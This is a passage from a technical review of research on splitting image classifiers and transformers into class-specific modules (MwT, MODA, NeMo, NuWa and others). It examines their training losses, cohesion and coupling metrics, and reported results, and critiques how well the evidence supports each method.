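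Raising the threshold can also raise cohesion. For ResNet18, another convolutional network, Qi and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 without retraining. Cohesion rose from 0.86 to 0.94, coupling fell from 0.36 to 0.24, and retention fell from 37% to 25%. The formula for cohesion contains no threshold, so before calculating it they probably removed from each picture's set any unit that the module had dropped. In the worked example, this step would raise cohesion from 0.70 to 1. If each remaining unit is used by more than 90% of pictures, cohesion can hardly be much below 0.8.

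A deeper problem with letting a trained mask generator decide which units a picture uses is that the generator could do the classifying itself. Suppose each of the ten units in the example gave the same output for every picture. The generator could still recognise the class and let through units 1 and 2 for cats and units 6 and 7 for dogs. The output layer would then identify the class by which units were on. Accuracy and cohesion would be perfect and coupling would be zero, although none of the units distinguished cats from dogs.

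This problem also occurs in systems that explain a prediction by selecting a few input features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, in noise-free classification with at least as many features as classes, a selector can pass on the correct class by selecting at most one feature. The predictor can infer the class from the choice of feature alone. According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), such leaks can produce unrealistically high accuracy whether or not the selected features are relevant.

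MwT and NeMo give their generators less freedom than this. Each generator in MwT is a single fully connected layer, so a generator near the input probably can't recognise a cat. In the last layers, the network has already done most of the processing needed to classify the input, so a generator may only need to read the class from the layer's features. High cohesion there could mean that the generator has learned the class labels, which the cohesion term in the training loss directly rewards.

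Giving a picture the wrong mask would test whether the label comes from the mask. If the network labels a picture of a cat "dog" when the dog mask replaces the cat mask, the label may come from the mask. This result would be ambiguous by itself, because the dog mask also removes any units that do detect cats. A better test is to use the same mask for every picture. In the example with identical units, a module that always keeps units 1, 2, 6 and 7 can't tell cats from dogs, even with a new output layer.

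### Which combination would be informative?

The most useful accuracy figure would come from testing a fixed mask, without fine-tuning, on pictures of all classes and comparing it with random modules that have the same number of units in each layer. If the outputs need rescaling after the generators are removed, the random modules should get the same rescaling.

Researchers would then need to report retention and coupling for each layer, including the layers that all modules share, with the chance level beside each figure. Low coupling throughout a network would mean something different from low coupling in only the last few layers. In one network trained with MODA, pairs of modules shared more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in each of the last three.

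Cohesion should be compared with the average index for pictures of different classes, because coupling compares whole modules and is on a different scale. In the worked example, the average index is 0.70 for two pictures of the same class and 0.18 for a cat and a dog. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison for groups of related tasks. It subtracts the average overlap between groups from the average overlap within them, then repeats the calculation 10,000 times with the group labels shuffled. Shuffling the picture labels would show whether a gap like the one between 0.70 and 0.18 could arise by chance, but a generator that recognises the class would also pass this test.

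These scores measure only what a module contains and can do, not whether the network depends on it. Only the necessity test would show that, and the published evaluations of MwT and NeMo don't include it.

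## Can training make a network divide by class?

Several research groups have changed how they train a network to see whether it divides more cleanly. MwT and MODA use the class labels to reward separation. Other groups make blocks of neurons compete, penalise connections or add noise, without reference to classes. If a network divided by class when trained in one of these ways, that would be better evidence that the division comes from the task.

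### Rewarding separate masks

The cohesion and coupling scores can't serve as training losses in their original form. They depend on whether a unit is on or off, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Qi and colleagues therefore compare the masks from MwT's mask generators by cosine similarity. For two masks a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

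It is 1 when the masks are proportional and 0 when no unit is on in both. Training then minimises

loss = classification error + α × (1 − average similarity within classes) + β × average similarity between classes.

Suppose a layer has three kernels. Two cat pictures get the masks (0.8, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.8, 0), and a dog picture gets (0, 0.4, 0.8). The cat masks have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and an average similarity of 0.3 to the dog mask. Training pushes the cat masks closer together and pushes the second kernel towards being used only for cats or only for dogs. The loss is stricter than the cohesion score, which would already be 1 for cats because both cat pictures use kernels 1 and 2.

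Qi and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 this way on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Accuracy averaged 93.3%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary training. Modules kept an average of 20.5% of the kernels, and coupling was 0.24. MwT's modules were even smaller on the four networks that CNNSplitter and GradSplitter had split after training. There, the average kernel belonged to about 1.5 of the ten modules, compared with 3.7 under GradSplitter.

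The cohesion term was necessary even though ordinary networks already have high cohesion. Without it, cohesion fell quickly as coupling fell. Pictures of the same class began to use different kernels, which makes the class's module larger.

Qi and colleagues found high coupling in an ordinarily trained VGG16, but their measure ignored how strongly each kernel responded. Because that network has no mask generators, they counted a kernel as used if any part of its output was nonzero. A kernel that responds strongly to ships and faintly to one corner of a cat picture would count equally for both classes. The result shows that ordinary training switches few kernels off completely, but the kernels could still respond much more strongly to some classes than to others.

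### Rewarding separate activations

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* does without mask generators. MODA applies its losses to the activations themselves, in fully connected layers as well as convolutional ones. In a convolutional layer, it first averages each kernel's output over all positions. If y(x) is the resulting list of activations for picture x in one layer, the three losses are:

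- affinity loss = 1 − average cos(y(x), y(x′)), over pairs of pictures from the same class;
- dispersion loss = average cos(y(x), y(x′)), over pairs from different classes;
- compactness loss = average Σ |yᵢ(x)|, over pictures.

Training averages each loss over the layers and minimises

loss = classification error + 1.0 × affinity + 1.0 × dispersion + 0.3 × compactness.

The compactness term pushes tiny activations to exactly zero. The other two terms barely penalize them, because a unit with a tiny activation for the wrong class hardly changes the cosine. However, the unit still counts as active and may end up in that class's module. Without this term, the modules of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 contained 3.6% of the network's weights instead of 2.7%. After training, MODA selects each module's units with a 90% threshold, as MwT does, and counts a unit as used when its activation isn't zero.

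With this design, a mask generator can't identify the class and pass it on through its choice of units. But the labels still enter the loss at every layer. If cats and dogs activate entirely different units in a layer, that layer has in effect already classified them, so the dispersion term rewards each layer for classifying as early as possible. The loss therefore favours the near-absence of overlap found in the last convolutional layers of MODA's VGG16.

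The tests covered VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNet, a smaller convolutional network. The datasets were SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two 100-class subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One subset contains randomly chosen classes and the other only dog breeds. Accuracy averaged 83.7% with MODA and 83.9% with ordinary training across all 15 combinations of network and dataset.

MwT averaged 63.0% in the same tests. It scored 90.6% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, close to the 90.9% that Qi and colleagues had reported, but it did badly on harder data and on MobileNet. On SVHN, the MobileNet runs averaged 32.9% with a standard deviation of 35.1, so some of them must have failed. Tuning may explain part of this, because Qi and colleagues had chosen α and β separately for each network and dataset, while the comparison used MwT's default settings.

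The difference is larger when modules are combined without further training. On the CIFAR-10 tasks where recombined MwT modules lost more than 40 points, MODA's VGG16 modules averaged 94.5%, within a point of the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 tasks, MODA and the ordinary network both averaged 78.2%, compared with 47.3% for GradSplitter and 6.8% for MwT. MODA has no generators to remove, so its modules avoid the mismatch that extraction may cause in MwT modules.

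### Small modules that are nearly the same

Module sizes vary greatly between datasets. In the table, "overlap" is the share of the whole network's weights that two modules have in common. The last column divides overlap by module size to give the share of one module's weights also found in another. For random modules, that share would be about equal to the module size.

| Network and data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, MODA | Module size | Overlap | Share of a module found in another |
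|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 91.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 70.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 58% |
| VGG16, ImageNet, random classes | 85.1% | 85.6% | 8.8% | 7.7% | 88% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 90.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% | 68% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 70.8% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 64% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet, random classes | 85.6% | 85.3% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99% |
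| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 89.3% | 8.9% | 4.4% | 49% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet, random classes | 85.3% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 95% |

On CIFAR-10, between a third and a half of each module is absent from a typical other module. On ImageNet, VGG16's modules look small, but about seven-eighths of each one is also in a typical other module. Training seems to have compressed the network more than divided it by class, producing a small core that serves most classes and adding little for any one of them.

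ResNet18 did not divide by class on ImageNet. Its modules are almost complete copies of the network, so good accuracy is to be expected. The number of classes can't fully explain the failure to divide, because CIFAR-100 also has 100 classes and ResNet18's modules there kept only 22.7% of the weights. Similarity between the classes isn't the main cause either, since modules for random classes overlapped almost as much as modules for dog breeds.

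MODA's module sizes are also hard to compare with those of methods that split a network after training. GradSplitter's modules for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 contained 58.7% of the weights, compared with 2.7% for MODA's, but GradSplitter chooses its units by a different rule. The gap therefore reflects both the training and the rule. Applying MODA's 90% rule to an ordinarily trained network would separate the two effects.

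### Replacing a weak module

The same paper tests whether a module from a strong network can improve a weak classifier. The strong network (VGG16 or ResNet18) is trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The weak one (LeNet5, a small, older network) is trained on the other five classes plus one of the strong network's. The strong network's module then supplies the logit for the shared class.

Logits from two networks may be on different scales, so MODA adds a calibration layer, a small fully connected layer that adjusts all the logits together. MODA trains only this layer, for a few epochs, on the weak network's data. Accuracy on the replaced class rose in 38 of 40 cases. The average gain was 10.1 points when the weak network had overfitted by memorising a small training set, and 14.0 points when it had trained too briefly. CNNSplitter's replacement method, which has no calibration layer,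 gained less than one point on average.

Both replacement methods used the same MODA modules, so the difference in their results is evidence for the calibration layer and doesn't show that MODA's modules are better than others. The calibration layer also learns from images of every class, and in the briefly trained networks, accuracy on the classes that weren't replaced rose by an average of 6.8 points. Training a calibration layer on the weak network alone would show how much of the gain depends on a new module.

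### Assigning each class its own pathway

*The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) goes further than MwT and MODA by deciding beforehand which part of the network belongs to which class. It works with spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and builds one separate pathway for each class. Its "Push-Pull" loss takes the logarithm of the total activity in the deep layers and subtracts the logarithm of the activity in the correct pathway. This equals

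−log(correct pathway's share of the activity),

which is zero only when all the activity is in the correct pathway. For a picture of the digit 3, training strengthens the "3" pathway and quiets the other nine.

Such a network may be useful, but its division by class is not a discovery, because researchers built it in. MwT and MODA specify less in advance. Their losses require separation between the classes, but training determines which units each class uses and how many.

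### Competition between blocks of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, split a layer into blocks. For each picture, the network keeps the block with the most energy and sets the others to zero. A block's energy is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. Only the winning block learns from the classification error on that picture.

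A softmax turns the energies into a probability for each block, and the extra loss is

average entropy of each picture's probabilities − entropy of the average probabilities.

Entropy is high when probability is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. The first term therefore favours a clear winner for each picture, and the second favours using the blocks equally over many pictures. Without the second term, one block could take over, because a block that wins more pictures gets more training and then wins still more. The method uses labels only in the ordinary classification error. In its main version, the blocks also compete for neurons, so their widths can change within a fixed total.

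Rossigneux and Haroun measure specialisation by the mutual information between a picture's class c and the winning block k:

MI = Σ p(c, k) × ln[p(c, k) / (p(c) p(k))].

This is 0 if the winning block gives no information about the class. With four equally used blocks, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39, which would mean that inputs from the same class always go to the same block.

Their main network has convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers of 512 neurons, and they divided the second of these into four blocks. On 100 ImageNet classes, mutual information was 0.65, compared with 0.04 for an ordinarily trained network split in the same way. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinarily trained network. A penalty that makes the weights themselves cluster raised mutual information only to 0.05. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, competition raised mutual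 information from 0.07 to 1.12, about four-fifths of the maximum, while accuracy fell from 80.7% to 80.3%.

The blocks match groups of classes. Each of the four was the most frequent winner for 23 to 28 classes, and classes from one broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance. Networks with more blocks divided the classes into smaller groups, which partly matched the larger ones. Of the pairs of classes that shared a block in an eight-block network, 27% also shared one in a separately trained 16-block network, compared with 6% by chance. No network had more than 16 blocks for its 100 classes, so the experiment could not show whether competition would give each class its own block if there were enough blocks.

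Rossigneux and Haroun also tested whether each block was necessary for its own classes. They assigned each class to the block that won most often for it, then ablated one block at a time and compared the damage to that block's classes with the damage to the rest.

| Network and layer | Accuracy lost on the block's own classes (points) | Accuracy lost on other classes (points) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
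| Competition, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary training, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competition, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary training, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the gap is almost the same with and without competition, although mutual information differed greatly between the two kinds of training. The ordinary network's blocks are arbitrary slices of a layer, and the way classes are assigned to them probably explains some of its 10.6-point gap. If a class is assigned to whichever slice responds to it most strongly, removing that slice should hurt the class more than average, even without any organised division. The third layer gives better evidence that competition produced specialised blocks, though these figures come from a single training run of each network.

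In a further control, Rossigneux and Haroun kept all blocks active during training and used only the extra loss to encourage competition. The energies still came to reflect the classes, but the networks did poorly with only the winning block kept at test time, so the blocks had specialised while still relying on one another.

### Penalising connections

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) applied a more general pressure, an L1 penalty, to networks trained on five calculations at once. The penalty is added to the loss in proportion to the absolute size of the weights, and it drives many of them towards zero. Each input is a pair of seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and the network must give the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The calculations share three hidden layers of 300 units,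 but each has its own seven outputs.

To find modules, Shi and colleagues zeroed every weight in turn and measured the change in each calculation's outputs. For each calculation, they kept at most the top quarter of weights in each weight matrix. They then scored how specialised the kept weights were. If pᵣ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to calculation r, the weight's score is

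(Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight scores 1 if it serves one calculation and 0 if it serves all five equally. A weight shared equally by two calculations scores 0.375, and one split 95 to 5 between them scores 0.88. The modularity score M is the average of these scores across weights, with important weights counting more.

Without the penalty, the median M over 30 networks was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three hidden layers. With a strong penalty, it reached 0.88 in the third layer, while the first layer stayed only weakly specialised. M in the third layer rose gradually, from 0.52 after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to 0.88 after 5,000. An L2 penalty, which shrinks large weights but rarely removes small ones, produced larger modules and less specialisation in the deeper layers.

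The modules also worked in new combinations. Shi and colleagues computed a(a + b) by feeding the output of the addition module into the multiplication module, without retraining. They also computed a² and ab separately and passed both to the addition module. With the stronger penalties, both routes matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b). In the worst case, the full network got 78% of the binary digits right.

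The result is less general because the designers had already separated the calculations at the output, which gives a network that loses most of its connections an obvious place to begin dividing. Shi and colleagues also chose and tested the masks on the same data, which may make the modules look somewhat better than they are.

These modules correspond to tasks rather than classes. The network performs all five calculations on every input, whereas an image classifier assigns each picture to one class. In another version of the experiment, the inputs were pictures of handwritten digits, but Shi and colleagues again looked for modules for the calculations, not for the digits. The experiment shows that a penalty on connections can separate functions that a network carries out in parallel. It doesn't test whether the same penalty would separate the parts of a network that recognize different classes,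 such as cats and dogs.

### Noise that grows with activity

A network may fail to divide even when its task consists of unrelated parts. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, gave networks four input numbers and asked for four outputs, each a different function of just one input. Four separate small networks could solve this task perfectly, but so could a network that mixes the inputs in its early layers and unmixes them later.

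Qian and colleagues added random noise to each hidden neuron's activation h during training, with variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the variance is the same however active the neuron is (additive noise). With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to the neuron's activity, as in many biological neurons. With α = 2, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to |h|.

To detect modules, they compared neurons by their inputs and turned the similarities into a matrix called a graph Laplacian. This matrix has one eigenvalue near 0 for each group of neurons that receives separate inputs. If a network has four clean groups, four eigenvalues are near 0 and the fifth is clearly larger.

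Networks trained without noise or with additive noise did not divide. With α = 1 or α = 2, four groups appeared. For a network with one hidden layer, the extra error caused by the noise shows what changes:

extra error = σ² × Σ w² |h|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum covers every weight w that leaves a hidden neuron with activation h. With additive noise, |h|^α is 1, so only the size of the weights matters. The network can then mix its channels without enlarging the weights, and mixing costs nothing. When the noise depends on activity, the cost also depends on which inputs make each neuron active. Nonlinear neurons seem to be essential as well, because a purely linear network stayed mixed even with α = 2.

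Qian and colleagues then dropped the noise and added a similar sum over all layers directly to the loss. The four groups appeared again, but an L2 penalty did not produce them. An L1 penalty made the connections in a small linear network sparse but not modular, and in the deep network it removed so many connections that the eigenvalues became unstable. This does not necessarily contradict the findings of Shi and colleagues, who measured which outputs each weight affects rather than which neurons share inputs.

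Stronger noise gave clearer groups but larger errors. The number of training examples needed for the groups to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. To learn that output 1 ignores input 2, a network needs examples that lie close together, and these become rare as the number of inputs grows.

These modules match independent functions with separate inputs, but image classes don't have separate inputs, since "cat" and "dog" both depend on the whole picture. In one variant, Qian and colleagues made two of the outputs depend on mixtures of the same two inputs. The first layer then formed three groups instead of four, with the two mixed inputs sharing one, while the later layers still formed four. This suggests that noise of this kind would do little to separate classes in an image classifier's early layers, though it might separate them in later layers, once the network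 has computed features that only some classes need.

### Does success here say anything about ordinary training?

The results for MwT and MODA show that a network can be divided fairly clearly by class and still classify small pictures in ten classes with good accuracy. In VGG16 and ResNet18, the division lowered accuracy by at most about two and a half points. The results don't show that ordinary training would produce the division, because the loss was designed to encourage it, and MODA's results on ImageNet show that such a loss is not always enough.

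The untreated networks in these experiments are more direct evidence about ordinary training, and most of them separated little. The clearest case is Qian and colleagues' noise-free networks, which mixed four unrelated functions even though separating them would not have reduced accuracy. There is even less reason to expect a classifier to divide by class, because its classes share inputs and many useful features.

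But ordinary training often includes dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training to prevent overfitting. Dropout acts like noise with α = 2, because silencing a very active neuron causes a larger disturbance than silencing a quiet one. Qian and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 5% also produced modular connections on their task. A classifier trained with dropout may therefore already be under mild pressure to divide, though not necessarily by class. *Dynamical Batching* (2026), which studies training that emphasises each class in turn, calls it still an active question whether useful modules emerge from ordinary training.

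## Can a vision transformer be divided into class modules?

MwT and MODA divide convolutional networks, which have a few thousand kernels to distribute among the classes. NeMo extends the approach to vision transformers.

Vision transformers required a different unit to mask. They have too few attention heads to divide among ten classes, so Bi and colleagues mask neurons instead. They define a neuron as any single output of a linear layer, not only a hidden unit of the MLP. Their main model, ViT-small, has 12 blocks and tokens of 384 numbers, and they count 41,472 neurons in it. That total fits a block with 384 outputs each for the queries, keys, values, attention output and MLP output, plus 1,536 hidden units. More than half of the neurons are therefore dimensions of a vector inside attention or of an output that a block adds to the residual stream.

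Each linear layer that NeMo divides gets its own mask generator, as in MwT. The generator computes a score for each neuron from the layer's input, averaged over all tokens. It then applies tanh, which squeezes the score to between −1 and 1, and sets negative results to zero. A score of −1 gives a mask value of 0, a score of 0.5 gives 0.46, and a score of 2 gives 0.96. The same value applies at every token, so a neuron is on or off for the whole picture, even if it is useful for only a few patches.

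Averaging keeps the generators small, but they still slow training. Ngo et al. (2024), who designed MODA, object that mask generators double the training time. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Bi and colleagues measured a smaller increase, about seven hours instead of five.

### The contrastive loss

NeMo keeps the two cosine similarities from MwT's loss, here called cohesion (within a class) and coupling (between two classes). Bi and colleagues argue that adding them directly to the classification error, as MwT does, treats easy and hard cases alike and can be unstable. They borrowed a formula from contrastive learning, a family of methods that train a network to place similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart:

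A = average over classes of exp(cohesion/τ)

B = average over pairs of classes of exp(coupling/τ)

contrastive loss = −log(A / (A + B))

total loss = classification error + α × contrastive loss

The temperature τ controls how sharply the exponentials separate high values from low ones. Suppose τ is 0.2, every class has a cohesion of 0.9 and every pair of classes has a coupling of 0.1. Then A is e^4.5, or about 90.0, and B is e^0.5, or about 1.65. The loss is −log(90.0/91.7), or about 0.02. If cohesion is 0.6 and coupling is 0.5, A is about 20.1, B is about 12.2, and the loss rises to about 0.47.

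When all classes have the same values, as here, the formula reduces to log(1 + exp(−gap/τ)), which depends only on the gap between cohesion and coupling. The pressure to widen the gap is about 21 times as strong at a gap of 0.1 as at 0.8. With MwT's sum, the pressure is the same at every gap, so training may keep reducing accuracy to further separate masks that are already well separated.

When the values differ, the exponentials concentrate training on the pairs of classes that overlap most. A cat and dog pair with a coupling of 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of a cat and ship pair with a coupling of 0.1. For cohesion, however, the formula gives the weakest push to the classes whose pictures agree least. A class with a cohesion of 0.9 gets about 4.5 times the push of a class at 0.6.

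In tests on the convolutional network VGG16, a temperature of 0.1 made cohesion very low, while 0.5 made the modules keep more units. Bi and colleagues recommend 0.2 to 0.3. The weight α matters more, because raising it shrinks the modules but eventually reduces accuracy too much. They set α to 0.1 or 0.2 for the transformers and to 1.0 to 1.6 for convolutional networks.

### From masks to a smaller transformer

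After training, a program applies the same 90% rule as MwT to the masks of all training pictures. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats, so the cat module keeps the neurons that are on for more than 4,500 of them. The rule counts how often a neuron is on and ignores the size of its mask value, so it keeps a neuron with a value of 0.01 for every cat but removes one with a value of 0.9 for only 4,000 cats.

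Removing a neuron deletes one row of its layer's weight matrix and the matching column of the next layer's. In attention, queries and keys must lose the same dimensions, so NeMo keeps only the dimensions that both masks keep. If the query mask keeps dimensions 1, 2 and 4 and the key mask keeps 2, 3 and 4, both layers keep 2 and 4. The values have a separate mask.

Residual connections are harder to handle, because the two vectors they add may have different lengths after masking. CNNSplitter solved this by keeping extra kernels, and MwT by padding both vectors with zeros. NeMo pads only the earlier vector to match the later one, which avoids some unnecessary multiplication by zero.

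According to Bi and colleagues' description, the next attention layer then reads only the dimensions that the preceding MLP writes to. In an intact transformer, it can also read what earlier blocks wrote to the other dimensions of the residual stream. If the code follows the description, the cut breaks some of these longer connections, and fine-tuning has to compensate for the loss. A method can avoid this problem by masking only dimensions that begin and end inside a block, such as the MLP's hidden units. Lee and colleagues point out that cutting a transformer along such inner dimensions often needs no repair.

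### Results on small pictures

Bi and colleagues tested two vision transformers, ViT-small and DeiT, each with 12 blocks. DeiT was designed to need less training data. The images came from CIFAR-10, SVHN and FashionMNIST, which each have ten classes.

| Model and data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, NeMo | Neurons kept per module | Cohesion | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 77.20% | 76.57% | 8.03% | 0.906 | 0.081 |
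| ViT, SVHN | 94.34% | 92.78% | 9.21% | 0.910 | 0.223 |
| ViT, FashionMNIST | 92.61% | 91.58% | 12.04% | 0.928 | 0.090 |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 78.40% | 78.26% | 15.02% | 0.969 | 0.139 |
| DeiT, SVHN | 95.29% | 91.70% | 11.92% | 0.926 | 0.199 |
| DeiT, FashionMNIST | 91.75% | 91.32% | 13.32% | 0.937 | 0.113 |
| Average | 88.27% | 87.04% | 11.59% | 0.929 | 0.141 |

Accuracy fell by 1.23 points on average and by 3.59 points in the worst case, DeiT on SVHN. The modules are small and overlap little in absolute terms, but in all six cases they overlap 1.4 to 4.6 times as much as random modules of the same size would.

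Bi and colleagues also adapted MwT to transformers, using the same neuron masks, to see what the new loss contributed. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, accuracy averaged 86.3% with ordinary training, 84.8% with NeMo and 80.0% with MwT. The paper's text exaggerates the gap by comparing MwT's 80.0% with NeMo's 87.0%, an average that also includes FashionMNIST. NeMo's modules kept 11.1% of the neurons and MwT's kept 26.4%. About two-thirds of MwT's total drop in accuracy came from DeiT on SVHN, where accuracy fell from 95.3% to 78.7%. In the other three cases, MwT lost 2.9 points on average and NeMo lost 0.8.

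A further experiment on vision transformers of three sizes changed only the loss. NeMo's modules kept 12% to 16% of the neurons, compared with 21% to 41% for MwT's, and NeMo's accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points higher. The two methods were much closer on convolutional networks, where modules kept 12.8% of the kernels with NeMo and 17.6% with MwT, at nearly equal accuracy. Bi and colleagues attribute the wider gap on transformers to the number of units. Their convolutional networks have about 4,160 kernels on average, and MwT's loss seems to work poorly with ten times as many masks to optimise.

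To test reuse, Bi and colleagues merged and fine-tuned modules for ten random sets of classes at each task size. The next table shows the results averaged over both transformers and the CIFAR-10 and SVHN datasets.

| Classes in the task | Neurons kept, NeMo | Neurons kept, MwT | Accuracy, NeMo | Accuracy, MwT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5% | 44.2% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 29.8% | 63.9% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
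| 5 | 40.6% | 82.7% | 89.0% | 87.7% |
| 7 | 48.7% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 60.8% | 86.3% | 84.4% | 81.0% |

A two-class module from NeMo uses 83% less computation than the whole transformer. Even the module for all ten classes uses 46% less, because 39% of the neurons fail the 90% rule for every class. So part of this reduction is ordinary compression, which would be useful even without dividing the model by class.

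### Why are two modules larger than twice one?

The two-class modules are larger than two average one-class modules would be together, even if those shared no neurons. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the two-class modules keep 18.80% of the neurons, while twice the one-class average is 16.06%. On SVHN, the figures are 20.22% and 18.42%. Bi and colleagues don't explain this.

The transformer's first block, which every module keeps whole, does not seem to explain the discrepancy. Even if the one-class figure is calculated over the neurons in all twelve blocks and the two-class figure over those in the eleven that NeMo cuts, the limit rises only to 17.5%.

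The order of the steps could also add neurons. If one class keeps a dimension only for its queries and the other only for its keys, the dimension belongs to neither module. But the program keeps it if it merges the two classes' masks before matching queries with keys. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of NeMo's four convolutional networks, which have no queries or keys, show a similar excess on SVHN.

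The random choice of classes probably contributes. If modules differ much in size, ten random pairs can easily include too many large ones. The results for larger tasks suggest this happened. Averaged over all possible sets of classes, each extra class should add fewer new neurons than the one before, since more of its neurons are already in the module. But for ViT on CIFAR-10, going from two classes to six adds 13 percentage points, and going from six to ten adds 26. The sampled sets therefore can't all be representative, unless the masks changed between tasks.

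### How strong is the evidence?

Bi and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ViT reached only 77.2% accuracy, while VGG16 reached 92.3%. A transformer this inaccurate is a poor proxy for the large pretrained models that people would want to divide into modules, because it may not have learned many of the general features that classes share in a better network.

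The average accuracy of 87.04% also doesn't show how well the modules perform, because it is the accuracy of the complete network with its generators running. Bi and colleagues report a module's accuracy only after fine-tuning. For DeiT on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned ten-class module reached 79.3%, compared with 78.3% for the modular network it came from and 78.4% for the ordinary network. The difference is small, but it suggests that fine-tuning may do more than restore the accuracy lost when the module is cut out.

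The reuse tests for transformers also lack a comparison with random modules, as MwT's tests do, and a comparison with the whole transformer fine-tuned on the same two or three classes. Without these comparisons, the result of 96.6% on two-class tasks is hard to interpret. Bi and colleagues kept the first block whole to protect accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether the earliest stage of a vision transformer can be divided.

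In one of two case studies that come closer to practical use, Bi and colleagues trained ViT-small with NeMo on pictures of planes, cars and hands, then fine-tuned the "hand" module to recognise the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. The module kept 47.6% of the neurons and reached 72.9%, compared with 72.3% for a whole transformer trained in the ordinary way.

The other case study started from CodeBERT, a transformer pretrained on code in six programming languages. Three more epochs of training with NeMo's loss produced a module for each language. After fine-tuning, the Java module detected duplicated code with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for the whole model. Brief extra training can therefore produce usable modules in a pretrained transformer. But these modules kept 39% of the neurons on average, more than three times the share in the picture experiments, although there were only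 six modules.

### Large pretrained vision transformers

Bi and colleagues tried NeMo on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Training took days or weeks, and performance fell as the number of classes grew. They attribute this fall to having fewer neurons for each class. Reducing the weight of the coupling term helped only partly.

Dividing neurons among classes raises a numerical problem similar to the one with attention heads. If ViT-small's 41,472 neurons had to form 1,000 modules without overlap, each module would get about 41, or three to four per block. If each module kept 11.59% of the neurons, as in the small experiments, the average neuron would serve 116 classes. With this many classes, a loss that penalises all sharing is probably the wrong objective, because related classes could reasonably share neurons that unrelated classes don't use.

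For a convincing test on a large pretrained model, researchers would first have to decide whether to look for class modules that ordinary training has already produced or to try to create them with further training. They should freeze the weights and search only for masks in the first case, and could continue training with a loss like NeMo's in the second. In both cases, they would need to keep the original output head and compare each module with random ones of equal size. Zhang meets some of the requirements for the frozen case, using one mask per class for all pictures and training it on equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the class.

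In *NuWa*, Wei, He and colleagues (2025) ran part of such a test on groups of classes. They started from DeiT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet, and derived smaller transformers for random groups of 10, 25 or 50 classes. They froze the weights and trained a mask over the hidden units of every MLP, along with a number for each block that sets how many units to keep. The loss was the ordinary classification error on pictures of the chosen classes, with no term favoring smaller models.

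This first step cut computation by 22.6% on average and raised accuracy on the chosen classes by 15.8 points. For groups of ten classes, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 97.7%. Wei and colleagues conclude that some weights in DeiT-Base harm the recognition of particular classes.

DeiT-Base chooses among 1,000 labels, and a mask trained on only ten classes can raise accuracy just by making the other 990 less likely, which may explain much of the gain. Wei and colleagues observed this effect in a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, and they strengthen it by giving the unwanted labels a large negative bias, such as −100. Their main comparison doesn't include the intact DeiT-Base with the same labels blocked, so it can't show how much of the gain came from removing neurons.

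The second step shrinks the model further. In attention, NuWa replaces the weight matrices with smaller approximations that don't depend on which classes the user wants. In the MLPs, it keeps the hidden units with the highest average activation on the chosen classes and adjusts the remaining output weights to make up for the missing units. The table shows accuracy after a total cut of 60% in computation.

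| Classes in the group | Intact model, fine-tuned | Random pruning | NuWa | NuWa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 91.8% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| 25 | 96.8% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 96.0% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 92.6% |

Wei and colleagues list random pruning among the methods that involve retraining, so it is fairer to compare it with the fine-tuned version of NuWa, which leads by 3.7 to 5.3 points. The choice of what to keep does seem to matter, although the adjusted weights may account for some of the lead. But a randomly pruned transformer still reaches about 90%, so high accuracy after retraining proves little about the mask. The same caution applies to NeMo's reuse results.

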